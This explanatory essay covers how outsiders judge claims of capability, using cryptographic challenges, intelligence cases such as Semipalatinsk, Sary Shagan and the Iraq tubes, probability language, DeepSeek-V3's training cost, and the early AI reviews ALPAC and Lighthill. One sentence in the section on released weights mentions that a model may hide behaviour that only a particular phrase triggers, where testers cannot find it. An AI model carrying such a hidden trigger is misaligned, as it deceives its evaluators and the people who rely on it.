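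RSA encryption allows the same kind of proof. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger number. Finding by hand that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes a little while, but checking it takes only a moment, and the difference grows enormously with longer numbers. In 1991 the company RSA Laboratories began publishing numbers for others to factor and destroyed its record of the factors. Anyone who publishes the factors of one has therefore shown that they can factor a number of that size.

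In February 2020 an academic team published the factors of one of these numbers, RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits, or 829 bits. Sceptics could check the result without trusting the team by multiplying the factors, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

The factors prove that somebody factored the number once, but not how long it took, what it cost or whether the method was new. The team used open-source software and a well-known method, the number field sieve, and the work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. The factors also don't prove that anyone can factor the 2,048-bit numbers in common use, which are far harder.

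If Anthropic or OpenAI had a practical attack on a common algorithm, it could prove this in the same way, by publishing the solution to a challenge far harder than any solved publicly. A partial weakness is harder to show. If an attack reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, no one can carry it out, so its discoverers have no solution to publish.

The claimants could demonstrate the attack on smaller keys, but they might solve those just by using a lot of computers. An assessor can deal with this by supplying the computer. Suppose the best public attack on an *n*-bit key takes 2^(0.5*n*) steps and a secret one takes 2^(0.4*n*). On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, a 110-bit key would take the public method more than a year and the secret one about five hours. If the claimants solved several fresh 110-bit keys in two days, they would have shown a real improvement. At 256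 bits, the secret attack would still take about 200,000 years on the much faster machine in the table. The assessor would have to let the claimants erase the machine afterwards and make sure it could not contact any others. The assessor would also have to assume that the advantage keeps growing in the same way for larger keys, although attacks sometimes become less effective as keys get larger.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can in principle go further, because it lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A company might use one to prove that it has a program that breaks small keys within a stated number of steps, without showing anyone the program. It would still have to persuade people that the result carries over to full-sized keys.

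Proving when a discovery happened is much easier. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of scrambled letters, and he unscrambled it two years later. The modern equivalent is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a document, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the text. Anthropic and OpenAI could each publish a fingerprint of their findings now. When the details come out, anyone could confirm that the companies had them by that date and had not improved the claim afterwards. A fingerprint does not show that the document is correct, but it would commit both companies to a specific claim that others could judge.

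Unless the claimants keep the subject of the proof secret, rivals can learn from any of these proofs which algorithm is weak, and perhaps roughly how weak. Soviet physicists drew a useful conclusion from a few missing papers, and a foreign laboratory with good AI models could learn much more from a solved challenge. If the weakness is in encryption that most of the internet still uses, it may be better to run the supervised test in front of a few security-cleared outsiders who don't work for the companies or the NSA, and to publish only the outsiders' names and their estimate of what an attack would cost.

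## Judging a rival's capability from outside

A company that wants to be believed can offer some proof of its claim without revealing its method. A rival government usually offers none, so intelligence analysts have to infer its capabilities from signs they can observe, such as buildings, purchases and bursts of heat.

Almost any sign has several possible explanations. The likelihood ratio described earlier allows for only two possibilities, that a claim is true or that it is false. But a claim can be false in many ways, and one of them may predict the evidence very well. With several hypotheses, the rule becomes:

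weight of a hypothesis = its probability before the evidence × the probability of the evidence if it is true

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the new probabilities. Even an alarming sign leaves the probabilities unchanged if it is equally likely under every hypothesis.

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, turned this idea into a procedure called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. The advice is sensible, but Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the procedure on intelligence analysts and found only mixed evidence that it reduced bias. The procedure also can't help with an explanation that nobody has listed.

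### The beam weapon at Semipalatinsk

In May 1977 the trade journal *Aviation Week & Space Technology* reported that the Soviet Union might soon have a particle-beam weapon able to stop every American ballistic missile. Such a weapon would fire atomic particles at close to the speed of light. The case came largely from Major General George Keegan, who had retired that January as head of Air Force intelligence after trying since 1975 to convince his colleagues. His main evidence was a research site about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. (It was the site where the remote viewer had drawn a gantry crane.)

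The Soviets were testing nuclear rocket engines there. In *The Death-Beam Gap*, Pike (1992) compares the beam-weapon interpretations with what American visitors learned on a tour in September 1992.

| What analysts saw | The beam-weapon reading | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long with concrete walls 10 feet thick | A particle accelerator and its power supply | A hall serving three test reactors |
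| Steel segments for underground spheres about 18 metres across | Chambers to capture energy from nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Tank cars full of liquid hydrogen | Cooling to keep a vacuum in the beam pipes | Deliveries for the tanks |
| Rings of sensors around the site | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Energy released in beam tests | Exhaust from the reactors |

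Each beam-weapon interpretation could explain what the analysts saw, but a nuclear rocket explained it better. A beam weapon might use some liquid hydrogen, but a nuclear rocket engine heats hydrogen in a reactor and expels it through a nozzle, so testing one in the open requires large tanks and produces large flames.

Suppose analysts had initially given a beam weapon a 20 per cent chance, a nuclear rocket 20 per cent and everything else 60 per cent. If the chance of seeing so much hydrogen was 10 per cent with a beam weapon, 90 per cent with a rocket and 2 per cent with anything else, the hydrogen would have cut the probability of a beam weapon from 20 to about 9 per cent. Now suppose the analysts had never thought of a rocket and had split its 20 per cent proportionally between the other two, giving a beam weapon 25 per cent and everything else 75 per cent. The same hydrogen would then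 have raised the probability of a beam weapon to about 63 per cent.

Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested a nuclear rocket. The United States had given up its own before the Soviet tests began, and the Soviets ran their tests when American satellites were not overhead. American analysts at first thought the sensors tracked drifting clouds of hydrogen, which was nearly right. Some later switched to the beam-tracking theory because the sensors were laid out so precisely, although a precise layout is just as useful for measuring radiation.

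Keegan did not convince the government. A contemporary *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* acknowledged "a great difference of opinion among officials", and President Carter, the defence secretary and the CIA all publicly denied that the Soviets had made such a breakthrough. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), objected that Keegan's case depended on a whole group of worst-case assumptions. Graham was not inclined to play down the Soviet threat, having just served on Team B, a panel of outsiders who accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet forces. For example, if a case depends on six independent assumptions that each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 26 per cent.

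The doubters correctly rejected the weapon explanation without knowing what the site was for. This is often possible because rejecting one explanation doesn't require having the correct one. But the site remained a mystery, and Pike thinks the furore gave Carter's administration the political push to expand American research on laser weapons. Pike's account also leaves questions open. The tests that American intelligence counted in 1976 do not match the dates the Soviets later gave, and there were suggestions that a reactor at the site had also supplied hydrogen for laser research.

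### The lasers at Sary Shagan

Sary Shagan, also in Kazakhstan, was the Soviet Union's main test centre for missile defence. The Pentagon published drawings of a building there with a powerful laser beam rising from it. The 1985 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, a Pentagon booklet for the public, said the Soviets already had ground-based lasers that could interfere with American satellites.

On 8 July 1989 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov took ten Americans to see the building. One of them, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, wrote a report that accompanies an article by Velikhov in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. The Pentagon had given the visitors no figure for the laser's power, but the Pentagon's drawings led them to expect something like the 2-megawatt American laser at White Sands, New Mexico.

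The visitors found 19 ruby lasers averaging about 5 watts each and a carbon dioxide laser with a stated power of 20 kilowatts. According to *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (1989), a set of fact sheets from NRDC, the environmental group that organised the trip, only 1 to 2 kilowatts of the carbon dioxide laser's beam reached the mirrors that aimed it at the sky, at most a thousandth of what the visitors had expected. Even a perfect 20-kilowatt beam from the laser's 30-centimetre mirror would spread to about 35 metres across at an altitude of 400 kilometres, where it would deliver about 20 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,360 from sunlight.

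The Pentagon did not change its estimate. A spokesman insisted the lasers could significantly damage a satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). This was a stronger claim than saying they could "interfere" with one, which might mean only dazzling a camera. The Pentagon was also requesting $94.5 million that year for similar American weapons, and cited the Soviet threat as justification. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, said the Soviets had duped the visitors by showing them a small part of a much larger system.

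Gaffney's objection was reasonable. The visitors had about three hours and no laser expert, and CIA analysts later told them that Sary Shagan might have a second laser facility. But von Hippel could largely rule out a powerful laser hidden in this building. Its beam would have had to leave via the same 30-centimetre mirror, which had no cooling and seemed to be plated with gold, a surface that absorbs about 1 per cent of such light. A 2-megawatt beam would have left 20 kilowatts of heat in the mirror, and any dust blowing in from outside would have burned through its coating. The mirror is better evidence than the stated power, for which the visitors had only their hosts' word.

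About a kilometre away, the visitors saw an empty underground hall 70 metres long. Their hosts said the Soviets had built it around 1970 for a high-powered laser and then abandoned the project. Velikhov writes that Soviet scientists persuaded their government to stop its beam-weapon programme at about the time of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the Americans' suspicion had once been correct but was out of date. A satellite can photograph a building as it goes up, but if the project inside fails, the building looks much the same.

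### The aluminium tubes

Analysts could not examine the equipment they had to judge in the Soviet cases, but in the Iraq case they had samples and still reached the wrong conclusion.

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter. It obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the uranium-235 needed for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear specialists, thought they were casings for small artillery rockets. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, published in 2005, gives the fullest account of the dispute. President George W. Bush had appointed the commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator.

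The rocket explanation fitted the evidence very well. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that its Nasser 81 rocket used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The Department of Energy pointed out in an intelligence note that Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 tubes of this alloy.

The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. They were narrow, and tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that a centrifuge made from one would do only a quarter to a fifth of the work of the prototype Iraq had built with German help before the 1991 Gulf War. Producing one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 machines. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly pursuing a bomb had run.

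The CIA's best reply was that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was not ideal. The tubes resembled old designs with aluminium rotors, the only ones Iraq had built without much foreign help. A contractor had also spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions a minute. The Department of Energy answered that one of the old designs had never enriched uranium beyond a pilot plant. The commission considered this part of the dispute more evenly balanced than the question about rockets.

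Other arguments for centrifuges were weaker. The CIA and DIA thought Iraq had asked for tubes too precisely made for a rocket, but the specifications were also looser than centrifuge builders normally want. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, engineers outside the CIA argued that inexperienced designers copying a foreign rocket would demand high quality to be safe. The agencies also thought the price, up to $17.50 a tube, was suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube without the strict specifications.

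Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a "cover story". If Iraq might have copied a rocket's dimensions as a disguise, an exact match between the tubes and the rocket is weaker evidence against centrifuges. Suppose an analyst starts with an 80 per cent probability that the tubes are for centrifuges, and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that centrifuge tubes would match Iraq's rocket by coincidence. Tubes for the rocket would certainly match it, so the exact match cuts the probability of centrifuges to about 7 per cent. But if the analyst also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Iraq would copy the rocket's dimensions to disguise a centrifuge programme, the probability falls only to about 46 per cent.

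An analyst should therefore ask how useful the disguise would have been. The Department of Energy noted that Iraq had to declare such tubes to inspectors whatever they were for. After the war, the former head of Iraq's uranium enrichment programme said that a rocket cover story would not have helped much because Iraq had trouble importing anything. The CIA could also have looked for more evidence. One of its officers suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket on which Iraq had based its own, but in September 2002 the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

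### How the specialists lost

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war with Iraq, the U.S. Intelligence Community completed a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and that the aluminium tubes, along with other purchases, were "compelling evidence" of this. The Department of Energy agreed about the programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with both of the majority's judgements. It accepted the Department of Energy's technical view and added that Iraq had bought the tubes with unusually little secrecy.

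The Department of Energy's view lost partly because the CIA also had specialists on its side. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. That judgement made the CIA more confident. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, and the centre later conceded that lightweight rockets typically use the alloy the tubes were made of.

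The question also shifted from what the tubes were most likely for to whether Iraq could use them in centrifuges. Every agency agreed that it could, and the CIA told senior officials about this consensus while acknowledging the dispute over the tubes' most likely purpose. Agreement that a use is possible is hardly evidence that it is happening if the object suits another purpose better, even though it sounds like support.

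When the agencies met to settle the text, the National Security Agency and the government's satellite-imagery agency sided with the CIA and DIA, leaving the Department of Energy and the State Department outnumbered. But the National Security Agency intercepts messages and the imagery agency interprets photographs, and neither kind of work gives much insight into centrifuge rotors.

The Department of Energy weakened its own dissent by accepting that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Without the tubes, the evidence for that was thin, and it included reports of a uranium purchase from Niger that turned out to come from forged documents. A former senior intelligence officer told the commission that the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's analyst denied any political pressure, but admitted that the department had not wanted to say before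 the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

The public heard even less of the argument. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) describes how the tubes became central to the administration's case that Iraq was a growing threat. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found striking differences between the classified estimate and the version the CIA published a week before the vote. The published version mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that those specialists included the Department of Energy's experts.

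After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, found no centrifuge work after 1991 and concluded that rockets best explained the tubes. It also found some puzzles. For example, Iraq used lower-quality domestic tubes in the same rockets while still demanding precise ones from abroad. The group attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

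The Silberman-Robb commission blamed analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq harden until even contrary facts seemed to confirm it. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself, since Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from them before 1991. It found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, though it had no mandate to investigate how politicians used the intelligence. The commission thought a fair look at the technical facts available in 2002 would have suggested that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets.

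### How likely, and how sure

The October 2002 estimate had another fault that was easier to fix. The agencies called the evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programme "compelling" but expressed only "moderate confidence" in the conclusion, and did not define either term.

The CIA had known since 1951 that analysts could agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it meant. That year, its Board of National Estimates warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a board member, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent had meant about 65 per cent, which startled the official, who had assumed much less. When Kent asked the other members, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

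Kent proposed assigning numerical ranges to a few standard phrases and using "possible" only when nobody could estimate the odds. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found that readers generally agreed about what "probable" meant but disagreed widely about many other expressions, so the vaguer words most needed fixed definitions.

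American agencies eventually adopted something like Kent's scheme. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| Directive 203 | Probability | Kent's nearest phrase | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | – | – |
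| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | – | – |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

The probability bands are still too wide for some decisions. If a government should act once a threat is more than 10 per cent probable, it can't decide whether to act from the phrase "very unlikely". An analyst who thinks the probability is about 15 per cent should give that number.

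Directive 203 also separates likelihood from *confidence*, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. Someone who has just found a strangely bent coin might also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence. One more head would barely change the first estimate, but it would raise the second to 67 per cent if every degree of bias had seemed equally likely beforehand. Low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the estimate, which is a reason to gather more.

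The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. The rule has not ended the confusion. A National Intelligence University paper released in 2024 noted that agencies used different criteria for confidence and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also pointed out that likelihood and confidence are not wholly independent. An analyst can't sensibly call an invasion almost certain and have low confidence in that judgement, because a probability near 100 per cent needs strong evidence.

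### Havana syndrome

From late 2016, American embassy staff in Havana reported sudden sounds or pressure in the head, followed by dizziness, headaches and other symptoms. More than a thousand American officials and their relatives around the world later reported something similar. Some suspected that a rival, probably Russia, was attacking them with a directed-energy weapon, perhaps one using pulsed radio waves.

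In February 2022 an expert panel studying possible causes of the symptoms for the intelligence agencies reported that pulsed electromagnetic energy, especially radio waves, "plausibly" explained the main features of some cases. It did not examine who was responsible. Seven intelligence agencies addressed that question in March 2023. Five judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was behind the reported incidents, with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence, and two judged it "unlikely", with low confidence. The panel's finding is compatible with the agencies' judgments, because a weapon may be possible even if nobody has used it.

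In January 2025 five of the seven agencies still judged foreign involvement "very unlikely". One of the remaining two now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype to harm a small number of the people who had reported symptoms. The second gave the same odds that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. Both had low confidence in these judgements.

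The agencies were judging different claims, so describing this as a vote of five to two is misleading. Suppose each of 1,000 reports had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a real attack. An adversary would almost certainly not be responsible for most of the reports, yet there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one real attack. The reports are not independent, since all of them depend on whether a weapon exists, but the example shows how "very unlikely" and "roughly even" can both be reasonable.

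More evidence has emerged since then about whether such a weapon could exist. In January 2026 CNN reported that the Pentagon had spent more than a year testing a portable device, bought in an undercover operation, that produced pulsed radio waves and contained Russian parts. In February the *Washington Post* reported that a Norwegian government scientist who doubted that such devices were harmful had built one, tested it on himself and developed similar symptoms. His test was uncontrolled, since he was the only subject and knew when the device was on, and neither report shows that anyone used such a device on American officials. Receivers that record radio pulses around embassies would be more useful, because they could show whether a burst occurred when symptoms began, as would be expected from a weapon but not from an ordinary illness.

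### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

Outsiders judging a rival's AI can look at chip purchases, prices and technical papers. This evidence can mislead even when the figures are accurate. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. It calculated this from 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

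Many people read DeepSeek's reported training cost for V3 as the full cost of creating a leading AI model, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $60 million, not counting buildings or DeepSeek's other chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei runs a competitor, but if his figure is right, DeepSeek's training was several times cheaper, rather than the hundreds of times suggested by the comparison with data centre spending.

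Others suspected that DeepSeek had invented the number. Outsiders could partly check it, because training a model takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In the reported hours for the main training run, the chips could have done at most about 9.5 × 10²⁴ at their standard peak speed. They would therefore have run at about 35 per cent of that peak, which is normal. The figure is believable for what it covers, although the number of tokens is also DeepSeek's own claim.

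Outsiders seem to have made the opposite mistake about Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 30 times the total for V3.

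Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, which may help explain the overestimates. A strong new model could come from more computing or better methods. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, an outsider who assumes last year's methods will overestimate the computing used by a factor of three. Kaplan can see Anthropic's real figures, so this is much better evidence than outside guesses, but the company has an interest in the subject. If Kaplan is right, a government that looks only for enormous training runs may miss some of the most capable models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Counting a developer's chips would still be useful, because Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

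### What released weights reveal

A government that has a model's weights can find out what the model can do without knowing what it cost. It can run the model on its own computers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and train it further to look for abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Analysts then don't have to infer the model's performance from indirect signs, and their main difficulty is designing good tests.

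Evaluators can learn from a model's weights how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens it was trained on, what was in them, or whether they included outputs from another company's models. The model may also have hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase, since testers cannot try every phrase. The developer may have better models it has not released, so the weights establish only a minimum for what it can build. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags American models by eight months is based on release dates. If DeepSeek keeps its models in-house for two months before releasing them and American developers keep theirs for six, DeepSeek is actually a year behind in building them.

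## From what a technology can do now to what it will do soon

A government that has run a rival's model knows what that model can do, but many of its decisions depend on what the next one will do. A *measurement* describes a capability on the day of the test, while a *forecast* predicts what it will be later and can't be checked until then. Assessors often turn claims about capability into forecasts. "No machine can do this yet" becomes "no machine will do this soon", and "they could build 500 by 1962" becomes "they will have 500 in 1962".

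A forecast needs assumptions that the measurement does not contain. The most obvious is the rate of progress. If an ability doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months

ability later = ability now × 2^(*t* / *T*)

The formula works only if no *bottleneck* holds progress back, so the forecaster also has to judge what might be too scarce, such as ore, money or an idea nobody has had yet. If the forecast concerns a rival, it also depends on the rival's intentions, because a country that can build a weapon may decide not to. An assessor can measure current capability perfectly and still misjudge the bottleneck or the rival's intentions.

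### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and his deputy James Conant told the US secretary of war that any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up with the American bomb project in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty. Intelligence estimates fell between these two. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that the earliest date "remotely possible" was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953.

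The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum of 20 September, written without knowledge of the test, repeated both of Hillenkoetter's dates.

The earliest possible date was a worse mistake than the most probable date, even though it was off by only about ten months and the most probable date by nearly four years. A best guess can be wrong through bad luck, but calling a date the earliest possible tells readers not to prepare for anything sooner, and the evidence was never good enough to justify that.

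The agencies were right that Stalin wanted a bomb and that his scientists were working on one. Their main mistake was to expect a shortage of uranium to hold the work back. The United States and Britain had been buying up the world's known high-grade ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and American experts thought the Soviet Union had little of its own. But Soviet teams had found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, enough to get their first reactor going, and they were soon mining in East Germany and Czechoslovakia on a huge scale. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had also given the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb, which saved them from some of the mistakes the Americans had made. Bush and Conant, whose forecast did not rely on an ore shortage, came much closer.

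The Americans were far better at detecting the Soviet bomb than at predicting it. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for a system to detect foreign nuclear tests, and by 1949 the Air Force was flying aircraft with paper filters that caught dust from the upper air. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter, above the threshold of 50 that set off an alert. The previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes, such as volcanoes and earthquakes, so this alert alone was weak evidence of a bomb.

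Chemists then analysed the dust on the filters. Splitting atoms produces a known mixture of radioactive elements that decay at different speeds. Molybdenum-99, for example, has a half-life of 2.75 days, and barium-140 has one of 12.75 days. In debris from a single explosion, the ratio of the first to the second halves about every three and a half days, so a ratio at a quarter of its starting value means the explosion happened about a week earlier. Other pairs of elements should give the same date. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, thought the dust more likely came from an accident at a nuclear reactor. In that case different pairs would point to different dates, because a reactor that has run for months builds up the slowly decaying elements while the others keep disappearing.

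Bush came back to chair a panel on the evidence. Its other members were the physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Robert Bacher, and Admiral William Parsons, who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight. They met on 19 September to review results from several laboratories, including Britain's analysis of air samples its own aircraft had collected. They all agreed that the evidence fitted an atomic bomb similar in composition to the one the United States had tested in New Mexico, and that it had exploded somewhere in Asia between 26 and 29 August. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

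The panel had an easier job than the forecasters, because the debris already existed and most other causes would have left a different mixture on the filters. But the filters could not have helped anyone in 1948, before there was any debris to collect, and a government that relies on detection alone learns about a capability only once its rival has it.

### The missile gap

Eight years later the agencies made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, in August 1957 and used the same rocket to launch Sputnik that October. American officials knew that the missile worked and roughly how far it could fly, but they wanted to know how many the Soviet Union would have.

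| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Estimate of August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 |
| Estimate of August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Probable number in 1961 | about 4 on operational launchers |

According to the 1958 estimate, the Soviet Union had the "technical and industrial capability" to field missiles in these numbers. That may have been true of Soviet factories, but politicians and journalists read it as a prediction. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

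The R-7 was a poor weapon. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep it fuelled, and preparing one for launch took most of a day. Its launch sites were enormous, expensive and easy to find. Khrushchev chose to build very few and wait for a better missile. An analyst could not have predicted that decision from the R-7's test flights, but an engineer who considered whether anyone would want 500 of these missiles might have.

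American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found no operational launchers outside the test range, but they had covered too little of the country to rule them out or to put a tight upper limit on their number. In August 1960, a single mission of Corona, the first successful spy satellite, returned more photographs of Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had. After a year of such missions, the analysts could check most of the places where the missiles might have been, and in September 1961 they cut their estimate.

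Any single number would have been misleading here. Suppose an analyst in 1958 had given a 30 per cent chance to a crash programme of 500 missiles and a 70 per cent chance to a token force of ten. The average is 157, which the analyst does not expect in either case. It would have been more useful to report both possibilities and the signs that would distinguish them, mainly new railway lines and large concrete pads. Kennedy's government still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

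### ALPAC and machine translation

The earliest official judgements of artificial intelligence came from scientific panels and concerned domestic research, so they involved neither spies nor secrecy. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University had shown a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It was a demonstration in the sense used earlier. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers had picked the sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machine translation in important fields might be a reality within three to five years.

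After ten years and about $20 million of government money, the agencies paying for this research asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories. The committee reported in November 1966.

ALPAC's evidence about existing systems was good. John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, had readers rate sentences from three human and three machine translations of the same Russian passages, and the human versions were clearly easier to understand and more faithful. In other tests ALPAC cited, people who read raw machine output were about a tenth less accurate in answering questions, and worked about a fifth more slowly, than people who read human translations. Human editors could correct the output, but then the machine saved little or nothing. ALPAC also considered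 whether the government needed machine translation. It found no shortage of translators, and pointed out that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in about 200 hours.

The 1966 ALPAC report saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". For general text, that careful judgement held up for a long time. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had illustrated a real obstacle in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a computer would need an encyclopaedia to work this out, and he could not see how anyone would give it one.

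ALPAC had said that the arrival of machine translation was not predictable, but funders mostly acted as if it was not coming. American funding for it nearly vanished for more than a decade, even though ALPAC had recommended continued support for basic research in computational linguistics and for work on tools to help human translators.

Zbigniew Pankowicz, who managed machine translation research for the Air Force, complained that ALPAC had used obsolete figures. The historian John Hutchins later objected that the committee had considered only the needs of American agencies reading Russian, which seems to me the better criticism. Canada and the European Community had to translate in several directions every day, and rough translations were useful to them. The European Commission bought Systran, a general system, in 1976. By 1977 a Canadian system was translating weather forecasts, which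 have a small vocabulary and few ambiguous words.

Around 1990, IBM researchers got past the bottleneck with an approach that ALPAC had not considered. Instead of trying to write down the rules, they had a computer learn from millions of sentences that the Canadian parliament had published in both English and French. Nobody in 1966 could have been expected to foresee this, because neither the digital text nor the computing power existed. ALPAC came close to making a fair forecast, which was that the known methods were failing and nobody could say when better ones would arrive.

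### The Lighthill report

In Britain the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill to review the whole field of artificial intelligence. Lighthill was a distinguished expert on fluid dynamics and had not worked on AI. He finished his report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973 with several replies.

Lighthill divided artificial intelligence into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters or guide missiles. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two by producing machines with some general intelligence. Lighthill thought that A and C were respectable but had progressed more slowly than hoped, and that B had largely failed. He wrote that discoveries had not produced "the major impact that was then promised"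 in any part of the field.

Lighthill put the most stress on the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that solves problems by trying out possibilities has to consider vastly more of them as the problem grows, so a method that works on a table of toy blocks fails in a real room. His chess example shows both the strength of this argument and its limits. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the positions to check by 35. A shortcut that programmers already knew cuts that factor to about six by skipping lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. Lighthill correctly noted that after 25 years of work the best programs played only as well as a decent club amateur.

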